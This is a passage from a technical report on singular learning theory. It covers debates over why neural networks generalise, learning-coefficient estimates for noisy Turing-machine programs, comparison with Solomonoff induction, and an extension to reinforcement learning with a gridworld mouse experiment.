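Jesse Hoogland, who also works on singular learning theory, thought the polynomial example was pathological because its redundancy doesn't depend on the function in an interesting way. He pointed to a network that fits a curve with straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the joint between them can slide along the line without changing the function. A simpler curve therefore leaves more joints free to move. Skalse agreed that his example was artificial, and that a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. But he said this depends on how the model represents functions, and that we have to establish it separately for each kind of model.

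Another commenter sketched how to do this for small networks. Suppose a network with three hidden neurons generates the data, and the learner uses four. The fourth neuron can duplicate one of the others and take over any share of its output, or it can switch off, which lets some of its weights take any value. If the data came from a network that needed four neurons, the learner would lose this freedom and λ would be higher. Skalse asked whether the argument simply assumes that the bias of neural networks matches the world. The commenter answered that it assumes small networks describe the world's processes better than large ones.

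The same reasoning works for many models that are not neural networks, such as mixtures and matrix factorisations. For each model, a truth is simple if the model can represent it with few components. Favouring such truths helps a learner if the process that produced the data has similar components. If an ecologist fits a mixture of normal distributions to a population that varies in some other way, the theory gives no reason to expect the favoured solution to be a good guess.

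### Why neural networks in particular?

Murfet and Skalse eventually agreed on most of this. Murfet distinguished the question of how a model with far more parameters than data points can generalise at all, when the BIC suggests it should not, from the question of why neural networks, out of all such models, generalise well on the datasets people care about.

Murfet thinks the theory comes close to solving the first puzzle, with remaining doubts about SGD, the large-data limit and the relatively finite variance condition. Skalse accepted this but didn't find the puzzle very mysterious, since an ideal Bayesian would give some probability to every computable model anyway. On the second puzzle, Murfet wrote that the theory gives no deep reason why neural networks succeed. Researchers don't know what distinguishes them from other singular models, or what makes a dataset "natural". Skalse replied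 that this was exactly his criticism.

Murfet does think that the theory makes the second puzzle more precise. Consider the average error of a single parameter setting drawn from the posterior. For n samples it is approximately

G = L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is roughly the loss of the best parameters and ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the log-probabilities of the data vary across the posterior. Someone who wants to know why neural networks generalise on natural data can therefore ask why L₀, λ and ν are all low there. Skalse agreed that this was a real reduction of the problem, but expected faster progress from studying the parameter-function map directly.

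Some of that progress would have to come from calculations for particular architectures. In 2023, Murfet listed results for networks with smooth units, bounds for shallow networks with kinked units, and a then-forthcoming proof by Aoyagi that λ stays bounded as layers are added to a network with linear units. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) covers deep linear networks and three-layer networks with kinked units. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the local coefficients of three-layer networks, assuming that some parameter setting reproduces the truth exactly. These networks are much simpler than a modern language model, and a value of λ for one architecture doesn't explain why that architecture suits natural data.

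A further comment on Skalse's post shows why a general bias against complexity isn't enough to explain why neural networks succeed. At most 1,024 functions can each take up 1/1,024 or more of a model's parameter volume, so about ten bits are enough to pick out any one of them, given a description of the model. If the model is simple, every function with a large share must therefore have low Kolmogorov complexity. This is true of polynomials as well as neural networks. But some simple functions may have shares so small that the learner will rarely find them. Neural networks may succeed because they miss fewer simple functions in this way. They do miss some, since a feed-forward network, which passes its input through a fixed series of layers, can't easily express a short program with a loop.

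A full theory would need to identify what is special about network architectures. One possible answer is universality, meaning that many successful architectures share the same large-scale behaviour and their details hardly matter. Another would be a theorem connecting λ in these architectures to a measure of simplicity that we have independent reasons to trust. Hoogland favours universality and expects a network's symmetries to determine which class of similarly behaving architectures it belongs to. Skalse doubts that the details matter so little, because fully connected networks generalise noticeably differently from convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the whole image.

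Public descriptions of the theory have sometimes claimed more than this. According to the summary of a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, the theory uses degeneracy in neural networks' loss landscapes to explain why they generalise. Murfet had already acknowledged in his exchange with Skalse that readers of introductory posts could get this impression, and called the criticism fair. He repeated in 2026, in the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, that showing generalisation is possible doesn't explain why it happens.

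### How slowly the limit arrives

Skalse's second objection is that the limit of unlimited data is uninteresting, because any well-behaved learner generalises once it has enough data to rule out all the bad solutions. He also doubts that the most singular points dominate the posterior in practice, as they do in that limit.

He illustrates this with the loss min(|x|, |y|), which is zero on both axes, like the crossed-axes loss x²y², but has kinks instead of smooth valleys. The region of low loss is a cross whose arms have constant width. If both parameters lie between −1 and 1, only about 10% of this region has both parameters within 0.1 of zero, however small we make the loss threshold, so the posterior never concentrates at the crossing.

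For the smooth loss x²y², the theory does predict concentration at the crossing, but only very slowly. At a threshold of 0.0001, which corresponds to about 10,000 samples, 18% of the low-loss region lies in the same central square. The share reaches 76% only at a threshold of 10⁻¹⁶. Even in this two-parameter model, a learner with a realistic amount of data would place most of its posterior probability away from the most singular point.

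Dmitry Vaintrob, who works on physics-based theories of neural networks at the research organisation Principles of Intelligence, develops the objection for large models in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He had earlier taken the opposite view in a comment on Skalse's post, where he expected realistic networks to have enough data for approximate singularities to be visible and thought the difference between SGD and Bayesian sampling was the bigger problem.

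Vaintrob now gives two reasons for doubt. Watanabe's theorems assume a fixed number of parameters, and in the worst case the amount of data needed to guarantee their predictions grows exponentially with some power of that number. He concedes that worst cases often don't occur in practice, so this argument is not decisive by itself.

The other reason is that a tiny change in the true distribution can remove an exact singularity. In Watanabe's test of reduced-rank regression, the true matrix had rank three, so three of its six singular values (the factors by which it stretches inputs along perpendicular directions) were exactly zero. With a rank-six model, λ was 17. If those three values had been a billionth instead of zero, the true rank would have been six and λ would have been 18, the same as for a regular model with 36 parameters. The only redundancy left would have been the trivial one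 from rescaling the two factors. Small errors like this are common in neural networks, for example when a network approximates a smooth function with units of a fixed shape.

But Watanabe could not have detected such a change with 500 observations, and 17 would still have been the better description of his experiment. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* similarly argues that early stopping and limited data can hide small differences in loss, as the noise in SGD does. The theory's arguments might therefore apply without an exact singularity. This answers Vaintrob if there is a wide gap between the large effects and the negligible ones, but his two examples are meant to show that the gap is often missing.

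### Low-rank factorisation

Engineers often adapt a large network by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which learns two thin matrices whose product modifies a full weight matrix. The two matrices together have far fewer entries than the full one. Vaintrob treats part of this process as Bayesian learning of a matrix factorisation, for which there is an exact formula that depends only on the singular values of the target matrix.

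To use singular learning theory here, we have to choose a cutoff and treat the singular values below it as zero and those above it as clearly nonzero. The number of samples must be much larger than 1/s² for every value s we keep, and much smaller than 1/s² for every value we discard. If the first hundred values are 1 and the rest are 0.001, any dataset with between a few hundred and a hundred thousand samples meets both conditions.

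Vaintrob reports that most singular values in trained networks roughly follow a power law, s_i = i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.5, 1/s_i² equals i, so if we keep the first 100 values, the number of samples must be much larger than 100 and also much smaller than 101. No dataset can meet both conditions, wherever we put the cutoff. The discarded values are also too large, taken together, to ignore. In a matrix with 1,000 singular values, the last 900 account for 31% of the sum of squares at α = 0.5 and 63% at α = 0.3.

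Vaintrob says that the singular approximation therefore fails badly and gets even the power law for the free energy wrong, though he leaves out much of the mathematics behind this last claim. He adds that the theory might survive if the important contribution comes from singular values that don't follow the power law, or if LoRA is a poor model of Bayesian learning in general. But the missing gap comes from the matrices, so it would cause the same problem in any large matrix factorisation whose singular values fall off gradually, possibly including a recommender system that factorises a table of users and films.

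### Modular addition in mean field theory

Vaintrob's other example is the network that learns addition on a clock face. In *Grokking as a First-order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel analysed the Bayesian version of this problem with mean field theory. Physicists use this method for systems with so many particles that each one responds mainly to the average effect of the others.

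In a wide network, the neurons play the role of the particles. Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan explain in *Mean field sequence an introduction* that the combined output of all the neurons determines the probability distribution of each neuron's weights, and these distributions in turn determine the combined output, so a solution has to satisfy both conditions at once. They tested this idea on a simpler problem by training 2,048 single neurons separately, each against the fixed output of a fully trained network. Together, these neurons formed the same clover-leaf pattern of weights as the original network and had a very similar loss.

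For modular addition, the analysis by Rubin and colleagues predicts that each neuron's weights behave like an independent draw from a fixed distribution. No single neuron has to be precise, because random errors largely cancel when the network adds up many neurons. The theory also predicts the share of the data at which the network switches from memorising to the general method. Vaintrob and Greenspan report that experiments confirmed the theory's description of the network to very high precision.

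The free energy of this solution has a different form from Watanabe's. To a first approximation, each neuron contributes a fixed number of effective parameters, so the total grows with the width of the network. Each neuron's contribution comes from an integral over the distribution of weights and need not be a rational number, whereas λ always is. According to Vaintrob, no region around a singularity controls the result. This description holds in an idealised version of the network until the number of samples becomes exponential in the number of neurons, so Watanabe's limit would apply only to datasets too large to collect in practice. The posterior therefore has a sharp transition that competition between two learning coefficients does not explain.

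This is the stronger of the two examples because it comes with a worked-out alternative that experiments support, but it involves only a two-layer network on an artificial task. Mean field theory also depends on having many interchangeable units, so it explains little about a mixture with three components or a small Markov model.

### λ as a thermodynamic measurement

Vaintrob doesn't conclude that researchers should stop estimating λ. The usual estimate is based on the average rise in loss around a solution. Physicists would call this a heat capacity, because it measures how much a system's energy increases with temperature. Researchers can measure it whether or not the system is near a singularity.

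For example, take a regular model with 1,000 parameters between −1 and 1 and let K be the sum of w_i²/i². The later parameters have less and less effect on the predictions. We can estimate λ as n times the average of K over the posterior, assuming a flat prior and weighting each setting by exp(−nK). The true value is 500, half the number of parameters, but the estimate depends on the number of samples:

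| Samples (n) | Estimate of λ |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 70 |
| 1,000,000 | 430 |
| No limit | 500 |

At 10,000 samples, the estimate of 70 is far from the true λ, but it is still useful because it means the data constrain the equivalent of about 140 parameters. Vaintrob thinks that estimates for real networks behave similarly, instead of leveling off as singular learning theory predicts.

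In *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*, Vaintrob and Panickssery found that the estimated learning coefficient grew linearly with the number of hours p on the clock face for networks that had learned the general method. For networks that had only memorised, it grew roughly with p², as does the number of sums in the addition table. The estimates could thus distinguish the two kinds of solution. Vaintrob now says that this result doesn't depend on the network being close to a singularity, and he takes the same view of several results by Timaeus, a research organisation that applies singular learning theory to AI safety. He would prefer to describe them all in the language of physics.

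Murfet responds to such objections that only experiments can show whether an approximation works at a given dataset size. He told Skalse that he was pleasantly surprised by how well the free energy formula worked with little data in Chen and colleagues' small network, and that its value for large language models was an open question. In the 2026 discussion, he added that Watanabe's results explain how the geometry of the average loss governs learning from finite samples, and that scientists in many fields use similar expansions successfully.

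Another participant in that discussion thought that theory could settle more of the question in advance. The answer depends on whether the terms in λ and m outweigh the terms that the formula leaves out. The participant tentatively guessed that in most reasonable cases neural networks start to generalise before the λ and m terms dominate, and was more confident about very wide networks. The participant also raised a case in which λ gives no guidance. Suppose that a learner accepts any function whose outputs are within a fixed tolerance of the training labels. Whole regions of parameter space then fit perfectly, the volume of good parameters doesn't shrink, and λ is zero. The learner's preference among these functions then depends only on the prior volume of each.

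For small models, such as Drton and Plummer's simulated mixture, the evidence favours Murfet. For wide networks, the mean field results favour Vaintrob. Most learners that are not neural networks haven't had a comparable test, but anyone who can sample a learner's posterior could run one by estimating λ at dataset sizes that differ by factors of ten. If the estimate stays level over several steps, a single learning coefficient describes the learner at those sizes. If it keeps rising, each estimate applies only at its own scale, and comparing it with another learner's λ makes sense only at the same scale.

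## Can the theory describe programs?

All the models so far have parameters that can change by small amounts, but changing one symbol of a computer program's code can make it do something else entirely. There is no volume of nearly correct programs around a correct one, so there is nothing for λ to measure. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) avoids this problem by letting a computer sometimes misread its code. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) works out how the structure of a program affects the geometry around it.

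Their subject is program synthesis, the search for a program that fits a set of examples. Each example here is an input paired with the correct output.

### Codes with reading errors

Both papers use Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write one symbol at a time on a tape. A machine is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a rule determines the symbol to write, the next state, and whether to move left, move right or stay. The table of rules is the machine's code. A universal machine can read any such code from a separate tape and carry out its rules on an input.

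The main example is a task called detectA, in which the machine must accept a string of As and Bs if it contains an A and reject it otherwise. A simple machine starts in a "reject" state and moves right past every B. When it reads an A, it switches to an "accept" state and stays there. It has two states and three symbols (A, B and blank), so its code has six rules.

In a noisy code, a rule gives a probability for each option, such as 99% for "accept" and 1% for "reject". Because the probabilities for each choice add up to one, a rule has two parameters for the three possible symbols, one for the two states and two for the three moves. That makes five parameters per rule and 30 for all six rules. The 18⁶ (about 34 million) exact codes are the corners of this 30-dimensional space, where every probability is zero or one.

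The universal machine draws a new sample each time it reads an uncertain entry. Clift and colleagues give the example of a machine that shifts a string to the left by the number on a counter. Suppose the counter is 0 or 2 with equal probability. Someone unsure which number was there would expect a shift of 0 or 2 places. But the machine can read a different number at each step, so it shifts the string by one place half of the time.

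If the universal machine runs for a fixed number of steps, each noisy code w gives a probability p(y|x,w) of ending in state y on input x. These probabilities define a statistical model, so the examples determine a likelihood and, with a prior over noisy codes, a posterior. Every exact program that is correct on all possible inputs minimizes the loss.

Such a minimum is usually part of a larger set. For detectA, Clift and colleagues found a 14-dimensional set of noisy codes that all give perfect answers, because their random entries don't affect the result. λ is therefore at most (30 − 14)/2 = 8, whereas a regular model with 30 parameters would have λ = 15. Rules that a program never uses also lower λ, so a task that a short program can solve has a low λ. For example, if six rules are enough to solve a task in a space with 240 parameters, Clift and colleagues' general bound gives a λ of at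 most 30, compared with 120 for a regular model.

Murfet and Troiani keep every output probability slightly above zero, so that its logarithm stays finite. They then replace the divergence K with a simpler function:

H(w) = the average over inputs x of P(wrong answer | x, w)²

Near a correct program, K lies between two constant multiples of H, so both functions have the same λ.

### Error syndromes and influence functions

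Let w_i be the probability of one particular misreading of a correct program, such as "reject" where a certain rule specifies "accept". For the exact program, every w_i is zero. The universal machine may read the same entry many times in one run, and an error syndrome records which of these readings went wrong and how. The influence function g_i(x) is the number of syndromes with a single error, of type i, that lead to a wrong answer on input x.

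When errors are rare, two of them seldom happen in the same run. The probability of a wrong answer on x is then approximately the sum of g_i(x)·w_i over all types of error. Squaring this sum and averaging over the inputs gives H to second order, and differentiating twice gives

½ ∂²H/∂w_i∂w_j = E[g_i(x) g_j(x)]

at the exact program, where E is the average over inputs. The Hessian is therefore invertible only if no influence function is a weighted sum of the others, which means that each type of error has its own distinct pattern of effects across the inputs.

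Suppose a code has two entries that the machine can misread, and there are two equally likely inputs. If the first entry matters only for the first input and the second entry only for the second input, then g1 = (1, 0) and g2 = (0, 1). The averages of g1² and g2² are both 1/2, and the average of g1·g2 is zero. To second order, H = ½w1² + ½w2², so the Hessian is invertible. If both entries matter for both inputs, then g1 = g2 = (1, 1) and all three averages are 1. In this case H = (w1 + w2)², and the Hessian is degenerate because raising w1 and lowering w2 by the same amount leaves H unchanged.

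That flat direction doesn't reduce λ from 1 to 1/2 here, as it would in an ordinary model, because w1 and w2 are probabilities and can't be negative. The noisy codes with (w1 + w2)² < ε form a triangle of area ε/2, so λ is 1, the same as for independent influences. The Hessian can therefore be degenerate because two entries have the same effect, without the program being more probable. λ does fall if an entry never affects the answer, or if errors in it are harmless unless another error occurs.

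### Error correction and separate paths

Error correction can make single errors harmless. Suppose a program does a calculation three times and takes the majority result. If each calculation goes wrong with probability w, at least two go wrong with probability about 3w². H is then about 9w⁴, so λ is 1/4, compared with 1/2 if the program did the calculation once.

Murfet and Troiani prove a general version of this result. If only d types of error can occur, and the program still gives the right answer after any C errors of these types, then

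λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1))

When C = 0, this is the usual limit of d/2, and a program's ability to correct one error halves that limit. The theorem applies to a restricted model in which all other errors are impossible. Some restriction is unavoidable, because no program can correct an error in the last state it writes.

In *Simple versus Short*, Murfet (2024) had already used error correction to argue that the Bayesian preference for simplicity is not just a preference for short descriptions. However, the rules that carry out the majority vote are also part of the code. The machine can misread them too, and each one can raise λ. Error correction lowers λ for the whole program only if it reduces λ elsewhere by more than these rules add, and the theorem doesn't establish whether it does.

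A program can also sort its inputs into two kinds and use different rules for each. An error in one set of rules can't affect the inputs that the other set handles. If entry i belongs to the first set and entry j to the second, g_i(x)·g_j(x) is zero for every input, and so is the corresponding entry of the Hessian. The toy case with independent influences is the smallest example. In a larger program, whole blocks of the Hessian are zero, except in the rows and columns for the rules that do the sorting. These zeros reflect how the program works, but they don't by themselves lower λ.

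### The detectA machine

Murfet and Troiani calculated the influence of every possible misreading of the simple detectA machine. They ran it for two steps on six short strings. Of the 30 misreadings, 24 never change the answer on their own. The table shows how many single errors of each of the other six types lead to a wrong answer:

| Rule, and the misreading | A | B | AB | BA | AA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
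| Blank in "reject": accepts instead of rejecting | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A in "reject": rejects instead of accepting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A in "accept": rejects instead of accepting | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B in "reject": accepts instead of rejecting | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B in "reject": stays instead of moving right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B in "reject": moves left instead of right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

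Most of these numbers make intuitive sense. On the string BA, for instance, the machine has to move right past the B to find the A, so it can go wrong if it stays put or moves left. The rule for reading an A in the "accept" state matters for the three strings that begin with A, because the machine uses it in the second step.

Three of the rows have non-zero numbers only for BA, so only four of the six influence functions are independent, and H curves upwards in only four of the 30 directions. In two of the flat directions, one misreading becomes more likely and another less likely. For example, the machine could stay put slightly more often if it also misread the rule for A in the "reject" state less often. But at the exact program the machine never misreads that rule, so it can't misread it less often. Murfet and Troiani note that both of these directions lead out of the space of noisy codes.

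We can use the table to bound λ for this two-step machine. When errors are rare, each of the six influential misreadings adds to the probability of a wrong answer, and none can cancel another. Each therefore contributes 1/2 to λ, so λ is at least 3. The Hessian alone would give a lower bound of only 2. The other 24 misreadings cause a wrong answer only in combination with another error. Murfet and Troiani's theorem shows that they contribute at most 24/4 = 6, so λ is at most 9, well below the regular value of 15.

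The table also depends on how the universal machine works. On the string A, the rule for A in the "reject" state makes the machine accept, yet misreading it once doesn't change the final answer. This is because, in the next step, the universal machine compares the current state with each of the six rules in turn and draws a fresh sample for every comparison. A universal machine that read the state once and stored it could give a different result.

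### Two programs for the same function

If Bayesian inference is restricted to exact codes, only the prior can distinguish between two programs that always give the same output. Noisy codes provide another way to distinguish them, because errors may affect the programs' outputs differently.

For example, suppose that program P gives a wrong answer if the universal machine misreads either of two entries, while program Q gives a wrong answer only if the machine misreads both. Without errors, P and Q behave identically, so they fit the data equally well. For P, H is approximately (w1 + w2)², so λ is 1. For Q, H is w1²w2², the crossed-axes function from the start of the report, so λ is 1/2 and m is 2. The free energy formula therefore implies that the odds in favour of Q grow in proportion to √n · log n. They rise by a factor of about 20 between 100 and 10,000 examples.

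Murfet and Troiani use the term structural Bayesianism for the view that the posterior can favour some algorithms over others because of their internal structure. This preference matters to anyone who wants to know which algorithm a learner has found, even when the algorithms make the same predictions.

The paper's direct comparison of two real programs doesn't show such a preference. One is the simple detectA machine, and the other erases the letters it reads and keeps moving left after accepting. Murfet and Troiani allowed only one type of error, in the rule for reading an A in the "reject" state. Both machines had the same influence function and a λ of 1/2. The case for different values of λ therefore depends on the general theory and on bounds like the one for error correction.

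A lower λ may also not be enough to determine the outcome on a realistic dataset. Murfet and Troiani expect the smaller terms of the free energy formula to be significant in program synthesis, and they describe λ as a starting point for the theory rather than a complete account.

### The synthesis experiments

Clift and colleagues tested their construction by sampling from tempered posteriors with the No-U-Turn sampler, a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. For detectA, they used datasets of 200 random strings and ran the machine for 10 steps. Their other task, parityCheck, is to decide whether a string contains as many As as Bs. It needs four symbols and six states, giving 240 parameters. For this task, they used datasets of 100 strings and ran the machine for 42 steps.

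The table shows their estimates of λ. The detectA figures are for two different temperatures.

| Task | Longest string | Estimate of λ | Value for a regular model |
|---|---|---|---|
| detectA | 7 | 8.1 and 6.5 | 15 |
| detectA | 8 | 4.6 and 4.4 | 15 |
| detectA | 9 | 5.3 and 4.0 | 15 |
| detectA | 10 | 3.2 and 3.4 | 15 |
| parityCheck | 5 | 4.4 | 120 |
| parityCheck | 6 | 4.0 | 120 |
| parityCheck | 7 | 3.9 | 120 |

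All the estimates are far below the regular values, as we would expect from highly singular models. But they can't all be accurate. When the datasets may contain longer strings, a correct program has to meet all the old requirements and some new ones, so the true λ can't fall. But the detectA estimates fell by about half as the maximum length rose from 7 to 10.

Part of the fall may be due to chance, since the estimates varied widely between the four datasets for each setting. Clift and colleagues wanted rough estimates that took little computation, and they say accurate ones would need much longer sampling runs.

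The tempering is another possible cause. It gave 200 strings the weight of only about 30. A program that accepted almost everything would be right about 97% of the time with a maximum length of 7, and 98% with a maximum of 10, because few long random strings contain no A. After tempering, its mistakes together would carry less weight than one untempered string. A program that rejected almost everything would be right on at least 80% of the parityCheck strings. The estimates may therefore describe crude solutions as much as correct programs. An estimate of λ depends on the scale at which we measure it, as Vaintrob pointed out for neural networks.

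The sampling experiments produced at least one correct program, the second detectA machine, which erases letters as it goes. But it came from a space of only 34 million exact codes. The space for parityCheck, still a very simple program by ordinary standards, has 72²⁴, or about 4 × 10⁴⁴.

Other researchers had found that gradient descent often fails to converge on complex synthesis problems. Clift and colleagues suggest that the search gets stuck in "siren minima", regions of wrong programs whose learning coefficient is so low that they have lower free energy than every correct program. Since a learning coefficient can't be negative, a siren minimum is possible only if its excess loss per example is less than λ log n / n, where λ is the learning coefficient of the correct solution and n is the number of examples. With λ = 8, this threshold is 0.21 for 200 examples and 0.007 for 10,000.

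More data therefore helps, as does a correct solution with a lower λ. A programmer could lower λ by giving the universal machine a richer language, in which a single instruction carries out several steps. Clift and colleagues think it reasonable to hypothesize that siren minima affect gradient descent as well as sampling. The theory can help identify the programs that a posterior favours, but it doesn't provide an efficient way to find them.

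### How much depends on the universal machine

Murfet and Troiani fix the available symbols and states in advance, so their machine can't simulate every possible program. They consider this a minor restriction, because a large enough set of symbols and states covers any finite collection of programs.

The fixed running time is a bigger limitation. A correct program may always finish in time, but an error can send it into a loop. The geometry around the program can then depend on when the universal machine stops, even if the correct program finishes long before that.

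The choice of universal machine also matters. Murfet and Troiani imagine one that recognises part of a program and looks up the result in a built-in table instead of carrying out the steps. Errors in the skipped steps would have no effect, so the geometry would not reflect the structure of those steps. The same code could also have different values of λ on two machines that both carry out every step.

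Murfet and Troiani therefore think that internal structure belongs to the process of running a code, not to the code alone, and that a program doesn't have one natural geometry. Kolmogorov complexity changes by at most a constant from one universal machine to another. Nobody has proved the same for λ, and they say it is unclear what such a result would look like. Until there is one, comparisons between programs are meaningful only for a specified universal machine and a specified kind of error.

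Other ways of making programs continuous may not work as well. Unused parts of a code will often lower λ in any such scheme. But Murfet and Troiani argue that in most schemes the geometry would have no deeper connection to how a program works, because small parameter changes would not correspond to meaningful errors in its execution.

### Solomonoff induction

Bayesian inference over programs is much older than singular learning theory. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting data by averaging over all programs, with more weight on shorter ones. This method, called Solomonoff induction, is the central idea of algorithmic information theory (AIT). No computer can carry it out exactly, but it has a guarantee that doesn't require independent samples or unlimited data.

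*From SLT to AIT*, a post from the AI research company Goodfire, compares this method with singular learning theory (SLT). It starts with a version in which all programs of some large fixed length T have the same prior probability. If the working part of a program takes up 100 bits, the remaining T − 100 bits can take any value. At least 2^(T−100) programs therefore behave the same way, which is at least 2^(−100) of the total. Shorter programs get more weight because they leave more bits free, just as degenerate solutions occupy more volume in a singular model.

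Because of this share, the learner's average over programs gives the data at least 2^(−100) times the probability that this one program gives them. This guarantees that the learner's total error, measured in bits, is at most about 100 bits more than the program's, however much data there is. Over 10,000 predictions, the extra error averages at most about 0.01 bits per prediction. Goodfire shows that this guarantee still holds if every program has limited time and memory, as long as we compare the learner only with programs that run within those limits.

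Solomonoff induction and the noisy model treat programs with identical outputs differently. Under Solomonoff induction, if one such program is 100 bits long and another is 110, the odds in favour of the shorter one are 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to one. Data can't change these odds, because both programs always make the same predictions. In the case of P and Q, by contrast, the odds keep growing as examples arrive.

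Goodfire then uses the same argument for models with continuous parameters. Take any reference setting of the parameters, and consider all the settings whose predicted log-probabilities differ from its own by at most ε on every possible input. Let V_ε be their share of the prior volume. After n predictions, the learner's total error in bits satisfies

total error ≤ error of the reference setting + nε + log₂(1/V_ε)

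The last term is the number of bits needed to specify the reference setting to within the tolerance ε. The post is about neural networks, but the derivation applies to any family of functions with parameters, including noisy Turing machines.

This result is more general than Watanabe's because it holds for any amount of data and doesn't assume that the inputs come from one fixed distribution. The bound still applies if a learner trains on outdoor photographs and then has to classify indoor ones. However, it limits only the total error, so a learner could predict well throughout training and make nearly all of its allowed errors immediately after the switch to indoor photographs.

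The bound is also looser. If V_ε shrinks like ε^κ for some κ, then choosing ε close to 1/n makes the last term grow like κ log n, which resembles the complexity term λ log n in Watanabe's formula. But in a regular model with one parameter, κ is 1 while λ is 1/2. Goodfire leaves open whether V_ε follows this power law in real neural networks, and how much the two measures differ in practice.

Another open question is whether learning with a neural network amounts to Solomonoff induction in a different programming language. With enough time and memory, a universal machine can simulate any network, so averaging over programs should do almost as well as averaging over the network's parameters. The post speculates that something like this is true, with extra bits needed to describe the network's architecture.

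The converse is probably false in general, since many architectures can't simulate a universal machine. The networks behind modern language models can if they write out intermediate steps, but the converse hasn't been proved even for them. The difficulty is that unused weights are more constrained than unused bits. If a short program leaves some of the network's units idle, their weights still have to keep them switched off so that they don't interfere with the calculation. In the constructions the post's author has tried, each bit of program length therefore requires more than one bit in the network.

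## Does it extend to reinforcement learning, evolution and brains?

Mixture models, neural networks and noisy programs learn from a given set of examples, but agents, populations and animals learn in other ways. To apply singular learning theory to each of these, we need to know what corresponds to the parameters and to the likelihood, and whether the learner changes as a posterior would. For reinforcement learning, there are a theorem and an experiment. For evolution, there are exact results, but only about simplified models. For brains, there is so far only an argument by analogy.

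### Reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learner tries actions and receives rewards instead of correct answers. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes the policy, so the parameters are again the network's weights. But this setup lacks a likelihood, because a reward is not a probability.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues supply one in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They replace the loss with regret, the reward that a policy loses on average relative to the best policy:

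G(w) = R_max − R(w)

Here R(w) is the average total reward per episode under policy w, and R_max is the highest average that any policy in the model achieves. They then use a principle from control theory that probability should be proportional to exp(−cost). With regret as the cost, n episodes of experience give policy w the weight exp(−nG_n(w)), where G_n is the regret estimated from those episodes. Multiplying this weight by a prior and rescaling gives a distribution over policies that serves as the posterior.

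Estimating the regret takes an extra step because an agent's episodes come from whatever policy it was following at the time, whereas any setting of a classifier's parameters can be tested on the same photographs. Elliott and colleagues weight each episode by how much more likely the candidate policy was to produce it than the old policy. If an episode consists of two actions, and the candidate gives each a probability of 0.9 where the old policy gave 0.5, the episode counts (0.9/0.5)² = 3.24 times. The environment's own probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, so the weight can be calculated without them.

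For this posterior, Elliott and colleagues prove a free energy formula with the same two main terms as Watanabe's, nG_n + λ log n. The learning coefficient λ measures how fast the volume of good policies shrinks as the allowed regret shrinks. A simple policy with high regret can therefore have most of the posterior probability until the agent has seen enough episodes.

The theorem requires that no episode can do better than the best policy's average from the same starting point. This is true in a maze where moves have no random effects, provided that the network can represent an optimal policy. It is false for a slot machine that pays ten coins one time in ten, because the best policy earns one coin on average and a lucky pull earns ten. At solutions that are only locally optimal, such as those reached early in training, the formula also needs a version of the relatively finite variance condition,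 which researchers have to check case by case.

Rewards also have no natural unit, whereas log-probability fixes the scale of an ordinary likelihood. If two policies differ by 98 in λ and by 0.1 in regret, the main terms put the switch between them at about 8,900 episodes. Doubling every reward would widen the regret gap to 0.2 and move the switch to about 4,100 episodes. The theory can therefore predict the order of the stages more reliably than their timing.

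In the experiment, a simulated mouse moved around an 11 by 11 grid. It earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and the reward shrank by a factor γ for each extra step. In a fraction α of the episodes the cheese could be anywhere, and in the rest it was in the top-left corner. Elliott and colleagues trained a network with 15 convolutional layers to choose the moves. They used REINFORCE, a basic gradient method that makes actions more likely if high rewards followed them. The grid has only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so they could calculate the regret exactly.

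With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the agents tended to pass through three stages, with long plateaus and quick transitions. The table shows estimates of λ from 25 runs:

| Stage | Behaviour | Mean estimate of λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
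| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Regret fell sharply at each transition while the estimate of λ rose, as the theory predicts. An agent that stopped training in the second stage would still go to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Alignment researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and Elliott and colleagues suggest that it happens partly because the posterior gives more weight to simple policies.

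They chose these values of α and γ because they produced both transitions most often. With some other values, the agents skipped the second stage. The estimate of λ also fell gradually during the third stage, although the behaviour hardly changed, so λ reflects how the network represents a policy as well as what the policy does.

The timing of the transitions fits the theory less well. If the gap in regret widens and the learning coefficients stay the same, the free energy formula puts the transition earlier. Elliott and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of gradient steps before the agent moved from the first stage to the second. At α = 0.6, lowering γ from 0.98 to 0.97 reduces the fitted number from about 990 to 740, as expected, since a lower γ penalises the first stage's wasted moves more heavily. But at γ = 0.98, raising α from 0.4 to 0.6 increases it from about 850 to 990, even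 though they argue that a higher α strengthens the incentive to leave the first stage.

The experiment tests a new objective, regret, with a familiar learning algorithm. REINFORCE takes noisy gradient steps, as SGD does in supervised learning, and Elliott and colleagues leave open how it relates to their posterior. They didn't compare the endpoints of the training runs with samples from the whole posterior. The result therefore extends the theory to a new kind of task, but it gives no evidence about learners that don't use gradients.

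### Selection as Bayes' rule

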